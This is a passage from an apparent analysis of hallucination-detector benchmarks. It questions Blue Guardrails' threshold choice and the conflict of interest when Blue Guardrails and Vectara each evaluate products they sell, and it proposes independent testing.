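Part of HHEM's poor result comes from how Blue Guardrails set its threshold. For detectors that return a score, the company chose the threshold with the best F1 score, which gives credit for catching hallucinations but not for correctly passing sound answers. With a weak detector, this favours flagging too much. A threshold chosen for accuracy would have given HHEM at least 55%, because flagging nothing would have achieved that. However, the choice of threshold can't explain a gap of more than 30 points.

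The larger concern is that the company that wrote the benchmark also sells the winning product, which matters even if nobody acted dishonestly. If the developers and the annotators share an understanding of what counts as unsupported, the detector will follow the benchmark's rules on borderline cases, and rivals built for other definitions will lose points on them. Developers may also improve a detector by studying its mistakes on the same answers later used to test it.

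The passage-level results make this concern more serious. Blue Guardrails' detector had an F1 score of 92.3% at locating the hallucinated text, against 22% to 24% for the three rivals that could attempt it. RAGTruth's two annotators agreed on only 78.8% of spans, though that figure uses a different measure. The detector may match human-marked spans so closely because it is excellent or because it has learned one team's annotation habits.

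Vectara's position is similar. It sells HHEM, runs the leaderboard that uses it, and lists its own Mockingbird-2-Echo model there in fifth place. HHEM beats LLM judges in Vectara's tests but comes last in Blue Guardrails' test. An independent team could test both detectors on answers that neither company had seen, with annotators who didn't know either product's verdicts.
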